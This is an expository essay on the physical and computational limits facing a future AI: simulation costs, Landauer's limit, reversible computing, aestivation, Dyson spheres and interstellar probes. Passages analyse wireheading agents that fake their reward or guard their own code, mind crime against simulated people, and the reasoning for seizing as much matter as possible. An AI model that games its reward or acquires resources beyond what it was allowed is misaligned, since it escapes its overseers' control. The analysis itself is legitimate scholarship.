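Wolfram's standard example is Rule 30, which updates a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. If a cell's left neighbour is 0, the cell becomes 1 when either it or its right neighbour is 1. If the left neighbour is 1, the cell becomes 1 only when it and its right neighbour are both 0. When the row starts with a single 1, the middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues without any obvious pattern. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the middle cell's value at a given step always takes at least roughly as much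 work as running through the steps.

Wolfram bases the idea on a view of computation that he describes in a talk, *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (Wolfram, 2016). He thinks that brains and natural systems, such as clouds responding to heat, perform computations of broadly equal sophistication. If he is right, even a superintelligence may have no shortcut for predicting what a cloud will do and may have to simulate the cloud step by step.

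Irreducibility limits exact prediction, but an approximate answer may still be easy to find. In long runs of Rule 30, about half of the middle values are 1s, so anyone who needs only the proportion doesn't have to compute each step. A forecaster can predict that July in London will be warmer than January without tracking individual clouds. An agent that only needs to choose between two actions may be able to ignore most of the details.

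Even when there is no shortcut to predicting a process, simulating it helps only if the agent can measure the starting state accurately enough and its computer can run the steps faster than the real process does. Otherwise, the agent may do better to run an experiment or wait and see what happens.

### Running human history

An AI might also simulate people as an end in itself, for example because its final goal is to create as many happy minds as possible. Or it might want to re-enact history. Wolfram suggests that future people who face no scarcity might study our well-recorded era and copy what people did in 2015, though he calls this one of his more bizarre hypotheses. He was talking about human descendants, and an AI would do the same only if it served the AI's goals.

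In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much computing a simulation of all human mental history would take. He assumed 100 billion people, 50 years of life each, and 30 million seconds in a year, which makes 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life. He multiplied this by estimates of how many operations a human brain performs each second, which ranged from 10^14 to 10^17. For comparison, he estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform roughly 10^42 operations a second.

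| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for one brain | 10^14 | 10^17 |
| Total that Bostrom gives | 10^33 | 10^36 |
| Total from his own factors | 1.5 × 10^34 | 1.5 × 10^37 |
| Time on the planet-sized computer, using the corrected total | 0.015 millionths of a second | 15 millionths of a second |

Bostrom's totals are too low by a factor of 15. His conclusion that the computer could simulate human history with less than a millionth of its power for one second is therefore wrong for the high estimate. This makes little difference to his argument, because the computer could still run more than 60,000 complete human histories every second.

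For this estimate, Bostrom assumes that a computer could be conscious if it reproduced a brain's processes in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. He also assumes that the surroundings need little computing, because the simulator can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, represent distant stars crudely, and fill in other microscopic details only when someone looks through a microscope. Computers inside the simulation are an exception because they have to give correct results, and Bostrom notes that simulating them might eventually take more computing than simulating the people. His count of operations leaves out energy and waste heat, which limit any real machine.

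An AI could more easily run a history that resembles ours than recover our actual past, which would take more than computing power. To reproduce what a particular Roman baker thought one morning, it would need information that may no longer exist.

Bostrom used these figures to argue that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations at our level survive to become this advanced, almost no advanced civilisations are interested in running such histories, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. His formula for the simulated share of people is

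Simulated share = (f × i × N) / (f × i × N + 1)

Here f is the fraction of civilisations that become advanced enough, i is the fraction of those that are interested, and N is the average number of histories each interested civilisation runs. If one civilisation in a thousand becomes advanced enough, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested one runs a billion histories, then f × i × N is 1,000 and about 99.9 per cent of people are simulated. Unless f is tiny, most people are unsimulated only if interest is extremely rare.

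Bostrom suggests that interest might be that rare because an advanced civilisation might learn almost nothing useful from simulating its ancestors, and could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. The first reason might apply equally to an AI, which also need not share human curiosity about the past. But an AI that valued minds for their own sake could use any amount of computing to run more of them. At the high estimate of the computing needed to simulate a brain, the planet-sized computer could run 10^25 minds at once at normal human speed.

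### An agent that feeds itself its reward

An AI could also bypass the outside world by producing its own reward. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies it with an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to replace any input from the world. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would use it.

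A reinforcement-learning agent acts to maximize its reward signal, so it keeps the box's display at the maximum, 1. Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least p per step, and not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), so the agent will use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, being just over two-thirds sure is enough.

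In this setup, a goal-seeking agent wants observations that show it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If actually reaching the goal would take ten steps and faking the observations would take three, the agent uses the box whenever p exceeds 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly, so it makes the box produce an easily predicted sequence.

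The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many theories about its environment as possible. It does not keep using the box, because feeding itself observations of its own choosing stops it from learning about the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may be the most suitable for a general AI. But an agent that wants to understand every part of its environment needn't care about the people in it, and might take things apart to study them.

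None of these delusions requires a rich simulated world. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to change one number and can still see its surroundings. The goal-seeking agent needs only a short series of false observations. An agent that uses the delusion box might still gather resources, because it must survive to keep receiving its reward. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the environment can replace the agent's program with a useless one. In that case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box has the same best strategy as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

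The article *Delusion Box* traces the problem to goals that depend only on an agent's inputs. It adds that Yudkowsky had already made a similar argument about AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement-learning agent that always finds the best strategy. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining an agent's utility over its model of the outside world instead. A gardening robot that valued healthy roses in this way would give a low score to using a delusion box, because its model would predict dying roses and false pictures of healthy ones.

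This solution requires an accurate model. The paper's reply is that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. The reply shows that intelligent agents need not wirehead, but engineers still have the difficult task of finding the roses in a model that the robot learned for itself. Ring and Orseau's argument is also narrower than it may seem, because their reinforcement-learning agent wants reward by definition, whereas a system that engineers train with rewards might learn to want something else.

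### Could simulated people suffer?

If a detailed enough simulation of a brain is conscious, people in a simulated famine really go hungry. Bostrom considers whether advanced civilisations might refuse to simulate their ancestors for this reason. He replies that creating a human race isn't clearly immoral, since we tend to think it very good that ours exists. Even if these civilisations all thought it wrong, they would still need an effective way to stop anyone from doing it.

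That reply concerns simulations of whole histories, which include the good as well as the bad. It is less convincing for an AI that simulates people only to predict them. To find out how one person would respond to a threat, it might create thousands of frightened copies of that person and delete each one after a few minutes. Writers on AI safety call this mind crime, and it could happen even if the AI had no wish to harm anyone.

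A less detailed model might avoid creating simulated people who can suffer. Bostrom describes "shadow-people", whom a simulator models only well enough that the fully simulated people notice nothing odd. But he doesn't know how much computing this would save, and he doubts that anything could behave exactly like a person without having experiences. Most forecasts don't need such an exact model. An AI can estimate how many of a million voters will turn out without modelling a single brain. The risk of creating someone who can suffer is greater when the AI wants to know exactly what one person would say over a long conversation, because crude models are least reliable there. An AI that cared about the suffering of simulated people could accept a worse forecast to avoid it, while an indifferent one would use whichever model predicted best for the computing it took.

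## How much matter, energy and time does computing need?

Planning and simulation run on physical machines, which need energy and must shed heat. In principle, engineers could make the energy lost in most steps of a computation as small as they like by running the machine slowly. The exception is clearing memory, which always loses a minimum amount of energy that rises with temperature. One can use that minimum to estimate how much computing a star could power. It is also the basis for the argument that an AI should wait until the universe is colder.

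### The cost of erasing a bit

Bit erasure means resetting a bit to a known state, usually 0, whatever it held before. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why this releases heat, following an argument that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961.

Before the reset, the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The laws of physics never merge two different states of a closed system into one. Whatever distinguished a former 0 from a former 1 must therefore still exist outside the bit, for example in the motion of nearby air molecules, so the surroundings now have twice as many possible states as before. Entropy depends on the number of possible states W through the formula S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), so doubling W adds k ln 2. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature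 T takes this much heat:

Least heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, it is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second, so an AI that captured all of this energy and computed at room temperature could erase up to about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second.

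The limit matters even for smaller machines, such as the planet-sized computer in Bostrom's estimate, which performs 10^42 operations a second. Suppose each operation erases one bit and the machine is as big as Jupiter. It would heat up until it radiated energy as fast as it used it. Erasing a bit takes more energy at higher temperatures, and allowing for that, the machine would settle at about 1,400 K, as hot as lava. It would have to spread out or erase fewer bits to run cooler at the same speed.

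### Computing without erasing

In the 1950s John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer showed that this is true only of operations that lose information. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so a second NOT undoes it. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. It outputs 0 for the other three pairs of inputs, so the original pair cannot be recovered from a 0.

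Reversible computing uses only steps that can be undone. One such step, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, so the gate can compute AND without losing the inputs.

Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done using only reversible steps. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs every step backwards until its working memory is blank again. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, reversible computing has no known limit on energy efficiency that applies to every technology.

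Even a computer whose other steps are all reversible must use energy for two tasks, according to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017). The first is blanking memory to store its answers, which takes at least kT ln 2 joules per bit. The second is correcting errors, which occur because heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit. An error-correcting code can restore the flipped bit, but it records the error in a spare bit that the machine must erase before reusing. A computer that makes ε errors a second therefore gives off at least ε × kT ln 2 joules of heat a second.

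Reversible machines also have to run slowly, because the slower they run, the less heat they emit (Quanta Magazine, 2025). If the heat per step is proportional to speed, two chips at half speed do the same work as one at full speed and emit half the heat in total. An AI with plenty of matter but little energy could therefore save energy by building more processors and running them more slowly, as long as its task can be divided among them.

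### What a kilogram of matter could do

Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could run if all its energy went into computing. A quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. For one kilogram of matter, E = mc² is 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't change the total rate, because each part then runs more slowly.

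Memory depends on entropy, since a system with more possible states can store more bits. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram in a one-litre volume could hold about 2 × 10^31 bits. Storing that much would require converting all its matter into radiation at more than 500 million kelvin, a state he compares to a thermonuclear explosion.

Removing errors would be just as hard. Even if the machine made only about one error in 10^10 operations, removing them would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd concludes that such a computer would have to run well below its top speed. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (2005) argues that the speed limit itself is lower, by a factor of about a thousand for computers that do many things at once and a billion for those that work one step at a time.

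Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful for thinking about what an AI might build, because it doesn't require controlling an explosion. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored a bit and performed 10^15 operations a second, the kilogram would perform 10^40 operations a second. That is still an ideal figure.

These limits restrict how long computing power can grow exponentially. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) quotes Lloyd's calculation that computers would reach the one-kilogram limit in 250 years if their speed and memory kept doubling every two years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that no civilisation could sustain such doubling for more than 600 years, even if it colonised space at the speed of light.

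### How far today's chips are from the limit

Almost all processors use a design called CMOS, in which switching a transistor charges a small part of the circuit and later releases that energy as heat. The energy needed for an operation has fallen by a factor of more than a trillion since the 1940s, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but progress is now slowing. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, puts the energy of one switch at about a million times the Landauer limit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts it at between a thousand and a million times the limit.

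Figures for a current AI chip fall within that range. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculates that Nvidia's R200 performs about 2.5 × 10^13 operations on 4-bit numbers per joule at its advertised peak. Each operation then uses 14 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at 300 K. But one operation requires many switches. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, assume 30 to 3,000 for an efficient design, which would put each of the R200's switches at roughly 5,000 to 500,000 times the limit. Real workloads use more energy per operation than the peak figure implies, and Sharma assumes 10^12 operations per joule for them.

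Much of the energy goes into moving data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on an older generation of chips, fetching 64 bits from separate memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a calculation on the chip took a few. Wires are also the main obstacle to improvement, because their capacitance per centimetre has barely changed in two decades.

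Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips have an even chance of becoming more than about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. Their central estimate is that the best possible CMOS chip would still use as much energy for one 4-bit operation as 74,000 erasures at the Landauer limit. A transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy to hold its state reliably, and charging the wires takes additional energy.

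Their estimate excludes chips that recover the charge. If the voltage supplied to a circuit rises slowly over a time t, the heat lost is (RC/t) × CV², where R is the circuit's resistance, C its capacitance and V the voltage. The supply can then take the charge back. Thornton points out that such a circuit must also be logically reversible. If it erases a bit, the charge has no path back to the supply and the circuit loses the full CV², about a million times the Landauer limit. Reversible computing could therefore save energy long before chips approach that limit. But the circuits also leak more charge the longer each step takes, so slowing down helps only up to a point.

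Working hardware is still at an early stage. Ice River, a test chip from Vaire Computing, used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes storing bits in the spins of single electrons at 4 K. Loss calculates that a device with properties already demonstrated would lose about 100 times the Landauer limit at that temperature.

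The heat released at 4 K understates the energy the device needs on Earth, where a refrigerator has to pump that heat out to surroundings at about 300 K. Even a perfect refrigerator releases 75 joules there for every joule it removes at 4 K. The Landauer limit at 300 K is also 75 times the limit at 4 K, so the device and refrigerator together would still release 100 times the limit for their surroundings. To erase bits with less energy, an agent needs somewhere colder to send the heat.

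### Cold or compact

Space is colder than the Earth, but a computer in space can lose heat only by radiating it, and cold surfaces radiate very little. Imagine that an AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light, and covers it with processors. In a steady state it must radiate all the power it receives. If it radiates only from its outer surface, then

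P = 4πr²σT⁴

where P is the Sun's power, r the shell's radius, T its temperature and σ the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 K each square metre radiates 459 watts, so the radius has to be 2.6 × 10^11 metres, or 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 30 K each square metre radiates only a ten-thousandth as much. The shell then needs 10,000 times the area and 100 times the radius.

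| | Shell at 300 K | Shell at 30 K |
|---|---|---|
| Erasures per joule | 3.5 × 10^20 | 3.5 × 10^21 |
| Erasures per second | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1.3 × 10^48 |
| Radius, in Earth-Sun distances | 1.7 | 170 |
| Time for light to go from the centre to the shell | 14 minutes | 24 hours |

The colder shell can erase ten times as many bits, but if both shells contain the same amount of matter, it is 10,000 times thinner. It also takes two days to send a signal from one side to the other. This delay would matter little to an AI searching for a proof, because it could give each processor its own candidates to check and rarely need to send messages. But if the AI were simulating a single connected world, in which each step might depend on what had just happened anywhere else, it would have to wait two days between steps. On the warmer shell it could take about 50 such steps a day.

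Signal delay already constrains chips. Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100. Lloyd considers an extreme way to reduce the delay, which is to compress a one-kilogram computer into a black hole about 10^-27 metres across. A signal could then travel around the computer in about the time it takes to flip one bit. The computer could perform as many operations per second as the one-litre version, but it would hold only 4 × 10^16 bits. Lloyd leaves open whether black holes can compute at all.

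### Waiting for a colder universe

An AI can't radiate heat into anything colder than the cosmic background radiation, however large it makes its shell. This radiation is now at about 2.7 K and cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that after about 1.4 × 10^12 years it will be colder than the radiation produced by the accelerating expansion itself, which stays permanently at about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. Since the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, a joule would then be enough for 10^30 times as many erasures as today.

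This is why they suggest that a civilisation might lie dormant until then. They call this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through a hot summer. On these figures, the energy in the Earth's mass would eventually power more computation than burning the entire observable universe would today.

Sandberg and colleagues proposed the aestivation hypothesis to explain why we see no aliens. It assumes that some civilisations matured long before ours, and that they can expand over large volumes, have solved their internal coordination problems, and can defend what they hold against rivals. It also assumes that at least some of them choose to wait, and that their waiting is largely invisible. An AI deciding what to do with its own resources needs fewer assumptions. It has to want computation or something computation produces, survive the wait, and keep both rivals and its own copies from using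 up the resources first. An AI that can pause itself would experience a trillion years as an instant, so impatience needn't stop it from waiting.

The factor of 10^30 is an upper limit, since computing produces heat that warms the machine. Sandberg and colleagues describe a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies that runs at close to the final temperature. Its power is around 10^-75 watts, and after each erasure it has to wait 10^17 years for the heat to leave. They consider 10^-8 K more realistic. Below that temperature, errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling does not prevent. The universe will cool to 10^-8 K in about 270 billion years, and a joule would then be enough for about 270 million times as many erasures as at 2.7 K.

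Proton decay could set a deadline that reduces the gain further. If protons decay after 10^33 years, a civilisation that wanted to use up a supercluster's ordinary matter before then would have to run so fast that its temperature stayed at 7.6 × 10^-6 K. Each joule would allow about 350,000 times as many erasures as at 2.7 K. Waiting would still be well worthwhile if the argument about temperature were right.

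### Why an AI could start computing now

Bennett, who had shown how to compute reversibly, disputed that argument in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), written with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. They accept Landauer's limit and the forecast of a colder universe, but argue that a computer doesn't have to send its entropy into the background radiation.

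They first build a simple model in which waiting does help. A computer fills a memory tape with errors and has to erase it. It gets energy from a reservoir that can supply work but can't absorb entropy, so all the entropy must go into an effectively infinite bath, which represents the background radiation. Erasing N bits adds at least N k ln 2 of entropy to the bath, which takes at least N kT ln 2 of work, where T is the bath's temperature. If the bath is cooling, the same energy can erase more bits later.

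Real stores of energy are different because almost all of them can also absorb entropy. For example, two blocks of metal might have the same heat capacity C, with one at 400 K and the other at 100 K. An ideal engine between them can use the flow of heat to power erasures and put the resulting entropy into the colder block. When both blocks reach 250 K, their combined entropy has risen by C ln(250²/(400 × 100)), or about 0.45C, which is enough for 0.45C/(k ln 2) erasures. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of deep space, so the blocks could power just as many erasures in a trillion years.

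Today's universe is full of temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and cold planets. An AI can use them to erase information now without losing anything it could have had by waiting. It needs the colder background of the later universe only once everything it controls has reached the same temperature.

For that later stage, Bennett and colleagues calculate what a warm reservoir is worth. An ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of the heat leaving the reservoir into work, where T_R is the reservoir's temperature and T the bath's. As the reservoir cools, this fraction shrinks. Adding up the work until the two temperatures are equal, and dividing it by the cost of one erasure, gives

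N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

If the reservoir starts ten times as hot as the bath, the second bracket is 10 − 1 − 2.3 = 6.7. If it starts a thousand times as hot, the bracket is 1,000 − 1 − 6.9 = 992. Raising the temperature ratio a hundredfold therefore allows about 148 times as many erasures.

Bennett and colleagues use the formula to compare a greedy civilisation, which uses every temperature difference as soon as it appears, with a patient one, which waits until the bath has finished cooling. In the table, the reservoir starts ten times as hot as the bath, which then cools to a hundredth of its starting temperature.

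| When the civilisation erases bits | Erasures, in units of C/(k ln 2) |
|---|---|
| At once, and again after every 1% fall in the bath's temperature | 6.72 |
| At once, and again after every tenfold fall | 20.1 |
| Only at the end | 992 |

The greedy strategy gains almost nothing after its first round. Halving the size of each fall doubles the number of rounds but cuts the erasures in each to about a quarter, so the later rounds add nothing if the civilisation acts continuously. At this stage, waiting is worthwhile, as Sandberg and colleagues said.

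Even then, an AI with spare matter could avoid waiting by building a large insulated container and trapping some of the background radiation inside. If the trapped radiation is colder than the AI's main reservoir, an engine between the two can power erasures and leave the entropy in the container. The AI can still use that heat when the universe outside is colder, which it couldn't do if it had released the heat into open space.

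The AI can repeat this as long as it can find matter for more containers, even matter too cold and inert to supply energy. Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation another reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible. The civilisation has a reason to lie dormant only after it controls all the matter within reach and has used up the differences in it. The same reasoning applies to any project that uses up order, such as arranging matter into a galaxy-sized work of art.

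The reply is strongest against the claim that an advanced civilisation would be inactive today. There is still a reason to save warm matter for the future, because waiting is still the better strategy once the differences are gone. An AI that accepted both papers would start computing now and let as little heat as possible escape, which matters for anyone searching for its waste heat. It would also have a reason to stop stars from shining into empty space.

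Both papers rely on idealised engines and insulation. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the background radiation will also get thinner, carrying heat away ever more slowly, and that its effectively finite size might undermine both arguments. They also note that reversible steps use energy if a computer performs them too quickly. If errors appear at a steady rate, the best speed is slow enough to save energy but fast enough to limit the number of errors. An AI short of energy might therefore run slowly for a very long time instead of shutting down and restarting later.

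### What computing already builds

Data centres show how demand for computation creates demand for land, power and materials. They are little evidence of what an AI would want, because for now companies decide how much to build. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that the International Energy Agency projects data centres' electricity use will grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, and that use by centres focused on AI will triple.

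Data centres used an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025. At the Landauer limit and 300 K, that much power could erase about 2 × 10^31 bits a second. The Sun gives out about 7 × 10^15 times as much power. Sharma puts humanity's total energy use at about 2 × 10^13 watts, of which data centres took about 0.24 per cent in 2024. If their use kept doubling every five years or so, it would exceed that total in about 45 years. A five-year trend can't support a forecast that long, but growth at this rate would soon need new sources of energy.

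Computing's total energy use has so far risen even as chips have become more efficient, because cheaper computation has made new uses affordable. *Photons = Tokens* compares this effect to that of James Watt's steam engine. Fast memory for AI chips is also a bottleneck, and the International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

Some companies now plan to put data centres in orbit, where solar panels can receive almost constant sunlight. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to run its AI chips on satellites, with two prototypes due to launch by early 2027. But a satellite has no air or water to cool it, so it must radiate its heat away. A radiator at 300 K emits 918 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.1 square kilometres of radiator, and more if sunlight or heat from the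 Earth warmed it.

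## Would an AI expand into space or stay compact?

An AI that wanted more energy than satellites near the Earth could collect might build collectors around the Sun and then send probes to other stars. It could also keep its computers close together and make them smaller and more efficient. Known physics permits both, so the choice depends on what the AI wants, how long it is willing to wait, whether it has rivals, and whether its distant copies would stay loyal.

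### Launching probes with six hours of sunlight

Writers who expect an AI to expand into space start with the resources it would give up by staying compact. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that the matter and energy within reach could power at least 10^85 operations, enough to emulate 10^58 human lives. He also thinks that a patient agent with no opponents or internal conflicts could take control of much of this matter and energy with no more than human intelligence.

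Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) describes how such an expansion could begin. They assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything in nature and automate any task people can do. In their scenario, machines start by laying one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and launchers that send metal into orbit, where factories turn it into mirrors. The mirrors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. If each batch of metal takes five years to become working mirrors, and half of Mercury's material is suitable, the machines use up the planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The mirrors then form a Dyson sphere.

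The energy goes into launching probes. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, an AI with small mechanical arms. The replicator lands on an asteroid and builds what it needs from the rock, including more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Launchers fixed in space, such as electromagnetic guns, accelerate the probes, so each probe carries fuel only for slowing down.

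These probes fly straight to their target galaxies rather than hopping from star to star, as ships do in most earlier plans. On arrival, each probe builds a new Dyson sphere and launches more probes to the surrounding stars. Two or three generations of copies would be enough to reach nearly every star. The table compares three kinds of rocket. Its last row uses mass estimates from Sandberg and colleagues.

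| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass of a probe with fuel | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes launched per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to collect the launch energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| The same with a 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |
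| Mass within reach, in superclusters | 1,900 | 12,700 | 69,000 |

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the farthest galaxies. That number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to more than 700 trillion. With that much dust, the slower probes would need at most about a thousand launches per galaxy. The design is almost as sensitive to rocket efficiency. If the fission rocket's exhaust were a tenth slower, the probe would have to be nearly five times as heavy.

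The six-hour figure could therefore be far too low. But Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit is a 500-tonne replicator, almost 17 million times as heavy as the 30-gram one, and even with replicators that heavy, the launch would take only thousands of years.

The figure of 69,000 superclusters comes from dividing the 2.27 × 10^52 kilograms within reach at 99 per cent of light speed by the 3.31 × 10^47 kilograms in one supercluster. It is probably too high. The two masses have almost exactly the same ratio as the two volumes, which suggests that the estimate gives the supercluster only the average density of the universe. Elsewhere in the same paper, Sandberg and colleagues assume that superclusters are 20 times as dense as their surroundings, which would reduce the ratio to about 3,400. An agent also might not be able to use the dark matter that makes up 85 per cent of the total mass, or the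 thin gas between the galaxies that makes up another 14 per cent. Stars account for less than 1 per cent.

### What does waiting cost?

In 2003 Bostrom argued that delaying the colonisation of space wastes enormous resources, because stars burn and galaxies recede while nobody uses them. The loss is enormous in absolute terms but a small share of what is available. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star turns less than 0.1 per cent of its mass into radiation over its lifetime, so an agent able to convert matter into energy would lose little by letting the stars burn.

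An agent that delays expanding into space permanently loses the galaxies that recede out of reach while it waits. If its probes travel at 99 per cent of light speed, the edge of the region they can reach moves closer by a little under one light year each year. By Armstrong and Sandberg's count, the agent loses roughly one galaxy a year out of four billion, so it would lose about 0.02 per cent of the total by waiting a million years.

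An agent that might destroy itself by hurrying should therefore take its time. Bostrom drew the same conclusion for people who want the future to contain as much value as possible, arguing that ensuring colonisation eventually happens matters far more than starting soon. The case for waiting is weaker if somebody else might take the galaxies first.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model civilisations that expand into space. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a fixed speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. No new grabby civilisation can arise inside its territory.

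Hanson and colleagues start from the observation that humanity seems to have appeared early. If life must pass n very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, the chance of passing them all within a time T grows as T^n. With n = 6, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most civilisations should then arise far in the future, around stars that outlast the Sun. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by proposing that expanding ("grabby") civilisations will fill the universe before then, so a civilisation that finds itself in empty space, as we do, must have arisen early.

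"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness" estimates how fast grabby civilisations expand from the fact that astronomers see none of their territories. A slow civilisation would be visible long before it reached us, whereas a fast one would arrive soon after its light. When fitted to these observations, the paper's model implies that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

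We cannot infer from the model that advanced agents choose to expand, because grabby civilisations do so by definition, and quiet ones could be much more common. The estimate of how often grabby civilisations arise also depends on the assumption that our own date is typical of when they begin. If the model is right, an AI expanding from Earth would, like any grabby civilisation, end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies rather than four billion. That is at most 0.7 per cent of Armstrong and Sandberg's total, if both papers count galaxies in roughly the same way.

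### Growing inward

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes two ways a society of machines could grow. In inward growth, a fixed amount of matter becomes better and better computers, until it is "computronium", the best possible computer for its mass. In outward growth, computers of fixed quality take over more matter until no accessible matter is left. Today's computer industry does both, by making chips better and by making more of them. Hutter expects growth to take the easiest path, and he thinks people already explore virtual worlds more than new physical ones, partly because space travel is expensive.

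Smart goes further, arguing in his transcension hypothesis that the inward turn is universal. The title of his 2012 paper claims that sufficiently advanced civilisations "invariably leave our universe". Dense computers do have advantages, above all shorter signal delays, but an advantage that holds for many agents does not show that every civilisation would turn inward.

The economic argument for staying compact is that an AI could gain computing power faster by improving its hardware than by expanding into space. For example, it might double the computing power of its existing matter every two years. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take more than eight years to reach the nearest star and, by Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate, another 31 years to build a Dyson sphere there. In those 40 years, computing power at home would double 20 times, making it a million times as great.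 The second star would add only as much energy as the Sun already supplies. Similarly, companies expand in cities long before they consider Antarctica, despite its empty land.

This is a good reason to improve hardware before travelling, but only while the doubling continues, which is at most 250 years on Lloyd's figures. After that, the AI can grow only by acquiring more energy and matter. Better hardware also makes the probes lighter, and they need fewer resources, so an AI that improved its computers first might expand more easily later.

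In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury propose that advanced civilisations move without spreading everywhere. Because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, they expect civilisations devoted to computing to migrate towards the outer galaxy, where starlight is weaker, and stop where matter becomes too scarce. They regard the drive to fill all available space as a biological trait that machines might lose.

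Their figures for starlight suggest that moving would help only a little. A large black object as far from the centre of the galaxy as the Sun, but far from any star, would settle at about 3.5 K. With no starlight at all, the background radiation would keep it at 2.7 K, so the move would allow less than 30 per cent more erasures per joule. A computer that ran on a star's full output would be much warmer than 3.5 K. They also overlook instrumental convergence in their remark about biology, since an AI needs no territorial instinct to want more resources.

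### What happens when parts of an agent are far apart

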